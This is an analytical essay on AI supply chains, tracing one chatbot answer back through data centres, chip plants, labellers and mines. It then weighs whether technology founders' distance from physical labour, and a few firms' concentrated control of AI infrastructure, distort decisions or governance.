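# AI Developers' Concentrated Power and Technology Leaders' Distance from Physical Labour

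## The physical parts, the workers and the owners behind an AI service

Companies train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models on AI infrastructure, which consists of chips, data centres, networks and a power supply. An AI service such as a chatbot depends on this infrastructure, although it looks like pure software to its users. Miners, machinists, electricians and data labellers all contribute to the service, and most of them never meet anyone who runs an AI company.

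Critics of the industry make two claims about this arrangement. The detachment claim is that founders, the people who started technology companies and usually still lead or control them, are so removed from physical and low-paid labour that it distorts their beliefs or decisions. The concentration claim is that a few firms control AI infrastructure, and that their control is a problem for governance whoever runs them.

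The claims that AI developers hold concentrated power and that technology leaders are distant from physical labour often appear in the same essay, but either could be true without the other. A founder who started on the factory floor and knows every plant in the supply chain could still decide alone which rivals and governments get chips. If several hundred AI companies of similar size were each run by someone who had never entered a chip plant or spoken to a data labeller, none of those leaders would hold much power, though all would know little about the labour behind their products.

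The two claims also call for different evidence and remedies. The detachment claim is about what founders believe, so testing it takes surveys of founders and comparisons of the decisions they make. The concentration claim is about who can refuse supply to whom. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) states it more generally, locating power over AI in control of finance, infrastructure and supply chains as well as in ownership of models and data. That version does not depend on a founder's character. A month on an assembly line might cure a founder's ignorance, but it would not change the company's market share. The claims still interact, since a mistaken belief does more damage when the person who holds it controls more.

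### One answer, from the app back to the mine

When someone asks Claude, the chatbot of the San Francisco company Anthropic, to explain a clause in a tenancy agreement, the reply depends on a long AI supply chain, the network of organisations and workers that supply the materials, chips, buildings, power, data and models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and calls the recipient downstream. NVIDIA, the Californian chip designer, is upstream of Anthropic. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of Thomson Reuters, an information company that builds its legal assistant by taking models from the developer OpenAI and training them further on its own legal data. Thomson Reuters is therefore downstream of OpenAI.

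The app is the last stage before the user. Software engineers and designers in San Francisco write the program that sends the user's question to a data centre and returns the answer. Model training comes before the app. Researchers and engineers at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, run thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well. Anthropic's researchers also do this from San Francisco, though most of the chips are elsewhere.

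Training also needs data work. People write sample answers, rank a model's replies, label images and screen out abusive material, and developers use the results to train or check their models. Scale AI, a San Francisco company, is a typical supplier. Cen and colleagues trace training data from it to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The labellers are often in countries such as the Philippines or Kenya. For harder material, developers use firms such as Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals for hourly work.

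The chips that compute the reply might sit in Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It houses more than 220,000 NVIDIA processors, and Anthropic rents all of it, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, generates electricity for the region, and the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, delivers it. Plant operators and line workers keep that supply going. The wait to connect a new generator to the grid in the United States is now about five years, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economist's study of the chain from minerals to models, so a developer with money and chips can still lack the electricity to run them.

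Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so chips need cooling as well as power. Pipefitters install the cooling loops, and technicians maintain the pumps. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* describes a design in which a mixture of water and propylene glycol circulates past the chips in a closed loop at about 45°C. Liquid that warm can release its heat to outside air through dry coolers, with few or no chillers and without evaporating water.

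Before a data centre can run, electricians, ironworkers, concrete crews and crane operators have to build it. A typical site is the Kentucky campus of TeraWulf, a data-centre landlord that began in bitcoin mining. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors list a twenty-year lease there among Anthropic's arrangements, for roughly 401 megawatts to be delivered across 2027 and 2028.

The servers reach such a building in finished racks. Assembly workers mount processors on boards, fit the boards into trays, connect cables and coolant lines, and test the result. NVIDIA contracts this work out to companies such as Hon Hai (trading as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. Most of NVIDIA's supply chain is in Asia, with some expansion into the United States and Latin America. Hon Hai, for example, assembles servers in Guadalajara, Mexico.

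Chip fabrication plants cost many billions of dollars each. In cities such as Hsinchu and Tainan, process engineers and equipment technicians at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) build circuits layer by layer on silicon discs. Advanced packaging then connects the processor to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

TSMC cannot print its finest circuits without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon. Optical engineers, physicists and precision mechanics build them in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, for ASML, the only company that makes them. This stage is therefore a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that one of them can halt the whole chain or set prices throughout it. If ASML stopped shipping and servicing its machines, TSMC would have no other supplier.

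Chip designers create the pattern that those machines print. NVIDIA, which is based in Santa Clara, California, and owns no chip plants, employs about 42,000 people. Of these, 31,000 work in research and development, according to its annual report for fiscal year 2026. They write and test circuit designs and work on the software that runs on the chips.

The supply chain starts with minerals. A standard rack server weighs about 15.8 kilograms, of which iron and its alloys account for 12.27 and other base metals such as copper and aluminium for 2.65, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks. The electronics also contain smaller amounts of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese-language models, estimates the metals that training uses up through wear on NVIDIA processors. Copper makes up the largest share, mostly because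 of the heatsink. Much of the world's copper comes from Chile, where drillers and truck drivers work open pits for companies such as Codelco. Cobalt goes into batteries. Miners dig most of it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the Chinese company CMOC runs large mines, and refinery workers in China process most of it, as Akimitsu shows.

Akimitsu also explains why a mineral used in trace amounts can matter as much as one used in bulk. An input's share of a product's unit cost is θ = *px*/*C*, where *p* is the input's price, *x* is the quantity each unit needs, and *C* is the unit's cost. A 1 per cent rise in *p* raises *C* by θ per cent. Suppose gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts, made up a thousandth of a chip's cost. Doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice, but cutting off the gallium would stop production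 altogether. The danger with such inputs is losing the supply, and a price index would not show that risk.

### Why several firms stand between the worker and the developer

Almost every link in this chain is a contract between separate companies. NVIDIA says it works this way to avoid many of the costs and risks of owning factories and to concentrate on design, quality control, marketing and customer support. Its suppliers buy most of the raw materials, and they rely on other companies for similar reasons, which adds more tiers. Tin may pass from a miner to a trader, a smelter, a solder maker, a component manufacturer and then the firm that assembles boards for NVIDIA. Another company buys the finished server and rents it to the AI developer.

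NVIDIA, which is near the downstream end of the supply chain, can only partly trace the minerals in its products. Its yearly conflict minerals filing, the *Specialized Disclosure Report* (2025), records that it has no direct relationship with any smelter or refiner, so it questioned 130 direct suppliers about its 2024 products. Most of them did not buy directly from smelters or refiners either and had to pass the questions to their own suppliers. The answers identified as many as 246 processing facilities, 39 of which took some ore from Congo or its neighbours, but NVIDIA could not establish where all of its tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold came from. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, also says it is "many tiers removed" from smelters. Both are among the better-resourced companies in the chain, and US law requires them to ask where these minerals come from.

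Data work is also subcontracted, but through fewer tiers. A developer signs with a data company, which may recruit through its own online platform or a local outsourcing firm, and the worker deals only with that platform or firm. Demand for labelling jumps while a model is in training and falls afterwards. A single project may need Tagalog speakers one month and radiologists the next. A developer that hired everyone itself would have to set up recruitment in dozens of countries and then lay off most of the staff.

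Cen and colleagues argue that firms specialise for efficiency, because specialists do the work better. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, count outsourcing risk and avoiding liability among the forces that shape AI supply chains, and argue that the lack of any overall design lets powerful participants take on minimal responsibility. The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. NVIDIA itself names avoided risk as a benefit of contracting out, and a contract that buys expertise usually transfers some risk too, so it is hard to infer a firm's motive from the structure of its supply chain alone.

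The structure limits what anyone in it knows, because each contract binds two parties and specifies a product, a price and a date. A developer can receive a million rated answers without learning the name of a single rater, and a rater may never find out which model the ratings went into. Outsiders also have limited information. Cen and colleagues built their public map from more than 13,000 documents and found about 9,700 organisations. They started from 36 model providers and relied on news articles, press releases and company blogs, so the map is densest around those providers and omits private deals. It also includes only organisations, not individual miners or labellers.

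### Who owns what

NVIDIA designs chips but has no plants to make them. TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, and Samsung both designs and manufactures chips. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own data centres full of servers and rent out compute, the computing capacity used to train or run models. Frontier developers own the trained models, and some own little else.

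Anthropic is the clearest case, because it had to disclose its commitments when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. In the first half of that year it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The chips, buildings and power are all on other companies' books, and those companies can borrow to build because Anthropic has promised to pay. This may change, as the company also plans to set up data centres of its own, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

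Some AI chips belong to companies that neither make nor use them. According to Forkast, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have arranged financing vehicles that buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. These vehicles are companies that exist only to hold an asset and the debt against it. Cape Fear Advisors put the debt of one vehicle at about $35 billion, with the chip company Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion. The chip behind a given Claude answer may therefore belong to a shell company that few of Claude's users have heard of.

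Other firms hold several positions at once. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and puts them in its own apps. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, so they compete with NVIDIA as well as buying from it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, joined this group when it absorbed his AI developer, xAI. It invested $10.1 billion in the first three months of 2026, of which $7.72 billion went into AI infrastructure, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. SpaceX also rents computing capacity at Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct rival, which pays $1.25 billion a month. The agreement runs to May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors note that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice.

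Shareholdings also tie these positions together. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have all invested in Anthropic, and all four sell chips or computing capacity. Suppliers invest in a developer, which then pays them for compute. Cen and colleagues point out that such loops blur the distinction between upstream and downstream. They write that some loops are a sign of a healthy industry funding its own growth, while others may be circular financing that inflates valuations. In either case, counting the competitors at one stage misses the influence a firm has through its stakes and contracts at other stages.

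Founders run only some of these companies. NVIDIA's co-founder Jensen Huang is still its chief executive, and Musk leads SpaceX. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists founder control first among the points of Anthropic's filing. The founders of Amazon, Microsoft and TSMC handed daily management to successors years ago. The detachment claim, as its proponents usually state it, therefore applies little to some of the most powerful owners in the chain, while the concentration claim applies to them in full.

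## The case that hidden labour distorts how founders see the world

The detachment claim is about cause and effect: the way technology companies arrange work changes what their founders believe. Its proponents seldom set it out step by step, but their arguments fit together roughly like this:

1. A technology company contracts out its routine and physical work, often to people in other countries.
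2. Its staff order that work through software, so they see results and prices but no people.
3. The product then looks like pure software to customers, to investors and eventually to the staff.
4. The founder puts the company's success down to invention alone.
5. Labour drops out of the founder's picture of how value is made, and decisions about pay, suppliers and profits suffer for it.

AI companies certainly contract work out, often through several tiers, but it is much harder to establish what their founders conclude from this. Most people who argue that hidden labour distorts founders' views have studied texts, software and workplaces, and inferred the founders' beliefs from those.

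### The "overthrow of matter" and the dumb waiter

The idea of a weightless digital economy is older than the current AI industry. In August 1994 the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, released *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994). The manifesto declared that the central event of the twentieth century was "the overthrow of matter". It divided economic history into three waves. Wealth came from land and farm labour in the first, and from machines and massed industrial labour in the second. In the third, the main resource was knowledge, defined broadly to include data, images, culture and values. A table contrasted the popular image of an "information superhighway" with the manifesto's own idea of cyberspace. It listed "Unions and contractors" under the superhighway and "Associations and volunteers"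 under cyberspace, so the people paid to build things belonged to the metaphor the manifesto rejected.

Their economics was better than the slogan. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a software company can serve its millionth customer with little extra material or labour. They also complained that accountants overvalue machinery and undervalue skills and ideas, which makes it harder for a software founder to raise money than for a neighbour with worn-out equipment. They conceded that the industrial age was not fully over and counted wires, cables and computers among the property that makes up cyberspace, but they said almost nothing about the people who make and install this hardware.

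The manifesto also predicted that cheap knowledge would destroy economies of scale and turn natural monopolies into competitive markets. This prediction has held up poorly for frontier AI. Anthropic's lease commitments are mostly for physical infrastructure, and few companies could take on commitments that large.

In 1995, Barbrook and Cameron, two media scholars at the University of Westminster in London, replied with *The Californian Ideology*. The title was their name for a mixture of hippie individualism and free-market economics, held together by the belief that new technology would free everyone more or less by itself. Much of the essay is a history of who funded and developed computing. The British government spent £17,470 on the Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine. American defence budgets subsidised successive generations of computers, the federal government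 supported the Internet for its first twenty years, and hobbyists invented the personal computer. Entrepreneurs, they wrote, often have "an inflated sense of their own resourcefulness" and give little credit to the state, their workers or the wider community, which is the fourth step of the detachment claim.

Barbrook and Cameron illustrated their point about labour with Thomas Jefferson, whom the digital optimists of the time liked to invoke. At Monticello, his estate in Virginia, Jefferson had a dumb waiter, a small lift that brought food from the kitchen to the dining room. It spared him from facing the enslaved people on whom his dinner depended. Barbrook and Cameron thought that well-paid engineers and entrepreneurs, whom they called the "virtual class", were in much the same position, enjoying the network while non-union workers made its chips in unhealthy Silicon Valley factories.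 According to *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025), this comparison annoyed Californian readers on nettime, the email list where the essay circulated, more than any other part of it.

It is a memorable image, but I doubt it supports the detachment claim as well as it seems to.

The lift kept enslaved people out of Jefferson's sight, but he owned nearly two hundred of them and knew who cooked his dinner. Barbrook and Cameron record that slavery troubled his conscience and that he still defended owning people as property. They also write that owners and well-paid staff in the virtual class feared that admitting how much public money had gone into their companies would justify higher taxes. People who keep quiet about others' contributions for that reason are still aware of them.

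The essay is a polemic argued from texts and history, so it can show that an ideology existed and what it left out, but not how many founders believed it. At least one powerful investor accepts the label. Schneider quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen telling the *New York Times* that the Californian ideology was "real and correct". The quote is good evidence of Andreessen's politics, but it doesn't show that he has forgotten the chip factories.

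### How people can overlook work they know about

Two older theories explain how people can overlook labour even when they know about it. One is Karl Marx's account of commodity fetishism. Barbrook discusses the inspiration he took from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* in an interview, *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023).

Suppose a weaver and a tailor never meet but sell their goods in the same market, where a coat trades for so many yards of linen. The exchange compares one person's work with the other's, but both experience it as a fact about coats and linen. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx called this fetishism, by analogy with religions in which people treat the products of their own minds as independent beings. He contrasted it with serfdom, where a serf who owes his lord days of work knows exactly what he is giving and to whom, because no price is involved. A developer that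 buys 100,000 labelled images at four cents each is in the weaver's position, because its budget shows a $4,000 expense but not the hours people spent drawing boxes around pedestrians.

Marx's theory of fetishism fits the detachment claim less well than people who use it tend to assume. Fetishism affects everyone who buys and sells, including workers, so it gives no reason to think founders see less than anyone else. Learning the facts does not remove it either. Marx compared the discovery that labour lies behind value to the discovery of the gases in air, which left the atmosphere unchanged. A founder could read a full audit of every supplier and still run the company by prices. If Marx was right, sending executives to visit factories would do little to change this.

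Standpoint theory holds that people's place in society, including their place in production, affects what they can easily know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea back to Hegel's account of master and slave. Marx and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács applied it to industrial workers, and from the 1970s feminist scholars applied it to women's work, much of it unpaid. One of the article's examples is a building with steps at the front, where a visitor in a wheelchair notices the missing ramp that most visitors overlook.

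The theory also explains why the less powerful group mainly has the advantage. Under colonial rule, Māori had to learn English to get by, while settlers could manage without learning Māori. By the same reasoning, to get paid, a data labeller has to work out what the client wants, while the client can go years without learning anything about the labeller.

Standpoint theorists distinguish a perspective, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which a group earns through a shared political struggle that outsiders can join. A low wage therefore does not bring this insight automatically, and the theory does not imply that every labeller understands the AI industry or that no founder could. It predicts which questions founders will tend not to ask, but one would still have to find out whether a particular founder has failed to ask them.

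### Mechanical Turk and the employer as inventor

The most detailed study of the interface itself is by Lilly Irani, a communication scholar at the University of California, San Diego. She studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small paid tasks. Amazon's engineers could not get software to find duplicate product pages, so they built a website where people around the world could check the pages for a payment per product. In 2006, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented the service alongside Amazon's data storage and processing to an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calling it "human-as-a-service".

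A client, whom Amazon calls a requester, needs only a credit card. The requester writes a task, such as naming the colour of a product in a photograph, sets a price and chooses how many copies to post. Programmers can do all this from within their own code, much as they would call any other function. Requesters can restrict a task to workers who live in certain countries, have passed a test or have a high approval rate from earlier requesters. Workers pick tasks from a list, but Amazon's site gives them no equivalent way to screen requesters. The requester gets back the answer, the time it took and a string of letters and numbers in place of the worker's name, and can then refuse to pay without giving a reason. Amazon takes a percentage of each payment.

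Requesters give the same question to several workers and accept the majority answer, or slip in questions whose answers they already know and drop the workers who fail. One requester used the logic game Mastermind as a test and found that it predicted accuracy slightly better than Amazon's approval rate did. Some small companies handled workforces of 60,000 people with checks like these, which would be impossible if anyone had to talk to the workers. Another requester, Dahn Tamir, said that the time spent reading a worker's email costs more than the worker's pay.

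*The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) draws on four years of involvement with this industry. Irani helped run a website and tool for the workers, attended three crowdsourcing conferences, formally interviewed several executives, talked informally with workers and others, and analysed Mechanical Turk's design in detail. She concluded that the platform not only gets employers' tasks done but also lets them go on thinking of themselves as inventors. Directing thousands of low-paid temporary workers would ordinarily make someone a manager, who has to argue over pay and dismissal. On Mechanical Turk, employers direct these workers by writing code and reading spreadsheets.

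One of Irani's examples comes from Stig Hammond, a technology blogger. When his company's automatic email sorting broke, he gave the job to Wamique, a promising colleague in a support role, and felt bad about it. The office nicknamed Wamique "the Human API", after the standard interfaces through which one program calls another. Irani argues that such episodes are embarrassing in workplaces where people see themselves as creative and free of hierarchy, and that Mechanical Turk removes the embarrassment by moving the dull work to strangers outside the building. She saw the result at a crowdsourcing event in San Francisco, where programmers spent a day building applications that depended on crowd workers, but only programmers and organisers were in the room.

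Such people have been left out before. In the early twentieth century, a "computer" was a person, usually a woman, who calculated ballistics tables for male scientists and engineers. Some of these women later programmed the first electronic machines. Irani cites historical work showing that histories of computing largely omitted them, which made it easier to attribute the invention to the hardware.

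Investors also reward founders for describing their companies as technology rather than labour. At one industry panel, the head of a crowdsourcing startup wondered aloud whether the company was a labour business or a software business. A venture capitalist replied that software gets a higher multiplier, the rule-of-thumb ratio investors use to price a company, and that he had hoped he was investing in technology. To take invented figures, if investors paid ten times revenue for software companies and one times revenue for staffing agencies, a firm with revenue of $20 million would be worth $200 million if described as a software company and $20 million if described as a staffing agency.

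This exchange, which critics of the industry like, counts against part of their case. An executive who asks whether the company is a labour business plainly knows that it has labour, and also has a large financial reason to describe it as something else. Much of Irani's material is likewise conference talk and marketing to clients, which is weak evidence of what the speakers privately believed. Prayag Narula, who had evidently thought a good deal about workers and founded a rival service to pay them more fairly, still spoke of giving clients a workforce as reliable as their software. Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge, gave Irani another explanation for the anonymous codes, saying that they saved employers time and prevented discrimination by race or sex. That may well have been the intention, but the codes could still have had the effect Irani describes.

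In Irani's study, the best evidence that people in the industry were mistaken is how they answered complaints about low pay. Some said the workers did it for fun. Others assumed the workers lived in countries where a small wage goes far. By Irani's account, most of them were in the United States at the time, and surveys she cites found that a significant minority relied on the site as their main source of income. These factual mistakes are convenient for the people who make them, and are what one would expect from employers who see only a worker's identification code. But they are mistakes about how workers live, and don't show that employers forget that labour creates value. Nobody counted how many requesters made them, or checked whether employers who meet their workers make fewer.

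### Nineteen months inside a startup

The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky got closer to the people in charge. In 2012 and 2013 he spent nineteen months at a San Francisco startup he calls AllDone, which ran an online market for local services such as house cleaning and wedding photography. In ASA SKAT's *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup* (2024), he describes his method as observant participation, in which the researcher does a real job in the organisation. He rose to director of customer support and managed teams in the Philippines and Las Vegas that he was also studying. This gave him a far better view than a visitor would get, but it also gave him power over the people he wrote about.

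According to a post he wrote for CASTAC, an anthropology blog, about 20 people worked in the San Francisco office, half of them engineers and designers, while 200 contractors in the Philippines worked from home. Wesleyan University's *In a New Book, Alumnus Examines Venture Capital's Impact on Startups* (2024) reports that the San Francisco staff had high salaries and stock options, while the Las Vegas staff earned close to the minimum wage and those in the Philippines less than $3 an hour. Together the two remote groups made up 92 per cent of the workforce, and as contractors they had no health insurance or pension contributions from the company.

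Shestakofsky reports in a conference paper, *Working with Algorithms*, that AllDone's algorithms relied on these workers' continual intervention, so the workers were not just a temporary substitute for unfinished software. By late 2015 investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars. AllDone is therefore strong evidence for the early steps of the detachment claim, namely that a business can look like a software company and be valued like one while more than nine in ten of its workers do routine work somewhere else.

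The AllDone study is much weaker evidence about founders' minds, and Shestakofsky does not use it that way. *Behind the Startup* (Shestakofsky, 2024) emphasises venture capital rather than greedy chief executives. Investors push a startup to grow as fast as possible to raise its valuation, and the company organises its work to suit them. On this account, a founder who knew every contractor in the Philippines by name would face the same pressure to keep wages low. Information was not obviously scarce at AllDone either, since part of Shestakofsky's job was to carry it between the offices. Even a close study of one company cannot show what its executives would have decided had they worked alongside the contractors. That would require comparing managers who are near their workers with managers who are far away.

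### Leo XIV on hidden workers and digital monopolies

Most writers on hidden labour say little about market concentration, but Pope Leo XIV addressed both in an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, in May 2026. He published it 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the conditions of industrial workers.

In paragraph 173 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that nothing in the world of AI is "immaterial or magical", which directly contradicts the 1994 manifesto. He says every quick and flawless answer depends on natural resources, energy and, above all, people. He mentions the workers, many of them young and most of them women, who label data and moderate disturbing material for minimal wages, and the children who crush rock to extract rare earths.

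The letter introduces power separately from labour. It observes that private companies, often with more resources than governments, now drive technological development (paragraph 5). These companies also control platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power, and so set the terms on which everyone else takes part (paragraph 95). Paragraph 109 connects power and labour by applying the principles of Catholic social teaching to AI. Concern for the common good means naming "the new monopolies of AI". Solidarity means recognising the hidden and often exploited workers who keep the systems going. Justice means asking who gets to train the models and who merely has to live with them. The letter's practical demands also cover both subjects. It calls for freeing technology from monopolistic control (paragraph 110), and for transparent supply chains and checks by companies on how their suppliers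 treat workers (paragraph 179).

A shared moral standard joins the two subjects here. Leo XIV does not argue that monopolies arise because labour is invisible, or that breaking them up would make it visible. Where he does discuss causes, he reverses the order of the detachment claim, which holds that hidden labour produces a distorted outlook. Paragraph 172 describes a technocratic mentality that treats people as objects to manipulate or resources to optimise, and paragraph 173 presents the exploitation of workers as a reflection of that distorted view. The outlook and the exploitation could reinforce each other, but the two accounts suggest different remedies, since a founder who already sees people as resources might visit a mine and come away with ideas for cutting its costs.

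The letter contains a counterexample to the idea that being close to exploited people makes others recognise the exploitation. In paragraph 176, Leo XIV asks pardon for the Church's delay in condemning slavery and acknowledges that some Church institutions once had slaves. Those institutions, like Jefferson, had plenty of contact with the people they exploited.

*Magnifica Humanitas* offers no evidence about what founders believe. Its moral argument does not need any, because whether a content moderator's pay is unjust does not depend on the company's founder having thought about it.

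## The case that distance from production is normal and does little harm

A person can accept that AI companies keep much labour out of their staff's sight and still deny that this does harm. People don't know about most of the work behind the things they buy. Many technology leaders also know factories and building sites well, and a company can hire people who know what its founder does not.

### Tin, pencils and prices

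The standard economic defence of this kind of ignorance comes from Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A planner would have to know which machine is standing idle, whose skills are going to waste and which steamer is sailing half empty. People on the spot know such things, but the facts change daily, and most of them can't go into statistics. An economy therefore has to leave many decisions to people who each know a fragment, and Hayek argued that prices coordinate those decisions.

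Hayek's example was tin. Its price rises when somebody finds a new use for it or one of its sources fails. A solder maker who sees the new price uses less tin or switches to another metal, which raises that metal's price and leads its users to economise too. Soon tens of thousands of people are saving tin, and perhaps a handful of them know why. Hayek thought it very significant that the rest don't need to know. He applied the point to labour too. A manager who finds skilled workers harder to get needs to know how much harder, but not why.

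*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) presents a similar idea as a story narrated by a pencil. The cedar comes from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Read also credits the cooks in the logging camps, the people who poured concrete for the dam that powers the mill, and the lighthouse keepers along the shipping route. American factories made about 1.5 billion pencils a year, but Read claimed that nobody on earth knew how to make one, including the president of the pencil company.

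A rack of AI servers is far more complicated than a pencil, and Cen and colleagues' map of the AI supply chain includes thousands of organisations. Jensen Huang presumably could not run a copper smelter or repair a lithography machine, and no reasonable person expects him to learn. If the detachment claim meant that founders should understand all the work behind their products, Hayek's and Read's arguments would already have refuted it.

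Read's story, however, is about know-how. It presents the graphite miner as someone with a skill the president lacks, and doesn't mention what the miner earned or how safe the mine was. A president needs far less knowledge to find out from accident reports whether a mine kills people than to run one.

Prices are also a poor guide to some harms. Suppose two mines sell identical tin and each spends $30,000 to produce a tonne. One stops propping up its tunnels, takes away its workers' identity papers so that they can't leave, and pipes its waste into a river. Its costs fall to $26,000 a tonne and it undercuts the other mine. The lower price leads Hayek's solder maker to buy more of this mine's tin, just as he would if it had struck a richer seam.

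Of these harms, injury is the one that prices reflect best. Miners who know that a tunnel is dangerous, and who have other jobs to go to, will demand extra pay, which economists call a compensating wage differential, so the cost of the tin reflects some of the danger. The extra pay shrinks if the mine hides the danger or is the only employer for miles. Coerced workers cannot leave, so their wage is a poor measure of how much the job harms them. Pollution falls on farmers along the river who have no contract with the mine.

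Hayek knew that prices have such gaps. In *The Road to Serfdom*, published a year earlier, he accepted limits on working hours and rules on poisonous substances, and he gave factory smoke as an example of damage that property owners do not bear. On that view, a founder can safely ignore conditions at the mine as long as a competent inspector monitors them. The defence then depends on the quality of inspection, which varies widely among the many countries in an AI supply chain. NVIDIA is required to ask where its minerals come from but could not trace them all.

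Hayek's argument also applies to miners. In a mine, the "man on the spot" is the miner, who knows which tunnel is about to give way. Hayek wanted decisions to use that kind of knowledge, and a buyer can't get it from the price of tin. His argument doesn't defend concentration either. He described monopoly as a halfway house between competition and central planning that few people like when they see it.

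### Leaders who know the factory floor

Hayek noted that prices work less well when they are rigid, and that buyers and sellers then adjust the other terms of their contracts. In AI infrastructure, the important term is often the delivery date. In February 2026 Elon Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Elon Musk*, that gas turbines were sold out through 2030. He had traced the delay to the blades and vanes inside them, which only three companies cast. Unlike the tin users in Hayek's example, who never have to find out why tin is scarce, Musk had to find out why turbines were, because he expects that SpaceX and Tesla, his car company, will probably need to make the blades and vanes themselves.

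Musk said in an interview that people who had lived in "software land" were about to get a hard lesson in hardware. This is close to the detachment claim, but he was applying it to everyone else, and the rest of the interview largely supports his view of himself as an exception. He estimated that 330,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or roughly three kilowatts each, including networking, storage, cooling for the hottest hour of the year, and a reserve for when generators are out of service. He also explained why he had switched SpaceX's Starship rocket from carbon fibre to stainless steel. His engineers could not make even a small section of the carbon-fibre hull without wrinkles, and the material cost about 50 times as much as steel. At the temperature of the rocket's liquid fuel, steel is also about as strong for its weight as carbon fibre. Musk's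 forecasts may be less reliable (he expects space to be the cheapest place for AI within three years), but he is plainly not ignorant of physical production.

Apple shows that a company can contract out its factories and still know them closely. Patrick McGee, a *Financial Times* journalist, describes this in *Apple in China* (2025). Apple sent engineers to China to train workers and paid for expensive specialised equipment in the plants, according to NPR Illinois' *How Apple helped China become a world leader in electronics manufacturing* (2025). Open Forum's *How Apple built China* gives McGee's estimate that since 2015 Apple has invested $55 billion a year in China's technological capacity, mainly in machinery and training. An interview with McGee on WBUR (2025) says Apple trained 28 million workers, more than the whole workforce of California. Apple's engineers can't have taught that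 many people in person, so much of the training must have been brief or second-hand. Even so, a client that buys the machine and sends someone to set it up is much closer to production than the employers Irani studied, who received an answer and a worker's code.

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who worked in China for several years, argues in *Breakneck* (2025) that tools and written instructions are only part of a technology. The rest is process knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by making things and pass on by working together. A novice cook with a fine kitchen and a detailed recipe can still ruin dinner. Designers who send production far away keep the drawings but gradually lose this skill and the ideas that come from solving problems on the production line. In Shenzhen, engineers and workers who had learned their trade on phones used that experience to make other products,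 such as drones. A Hoover Institution interview with McGee similarly describes how manufacturing knowledge that Apple transferred later benefited its Chinese competitors Huawei and Xiaomi.

Wang's argument counts against the idea that distance is harmless, but the loss he describes is commercial and national, and it would be just as large if every factory worker were well paid. His argument is also relevant to Musk, who wants to build an enormous chip plant. Musk told Patel that he didn't yet know how to build one and would figure it out. When Patel raised the process knowledge of the thousands of PhDs who run the plants in Taiwan, Musk replied that the work needs competent people but not PhDs. He also said a new plant takes about five years to reach volume production with few defects. If Wang is right, the staff spend much of that time acquiring process knowledge, and more money can only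 partly shorten the process.

Frontier developers have also had to learn about construction. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office about shortages at every stage of building AI infrastructure. Waits for critical equipment often exceeded two years. Lehane asked for a national reserve of copper, aluminium and processed rare earths, and for more training in skills such as transformer manufacturing and high-voltage cable installation. Over five years, OpenAI's plans alone would require an estimated 20 per cent of the country's existing workforce of tradespeople such as specialised electricians and mechanics. Elsewhere OpenAI called labour shortages "a growing constraint" on American leadership in AI.

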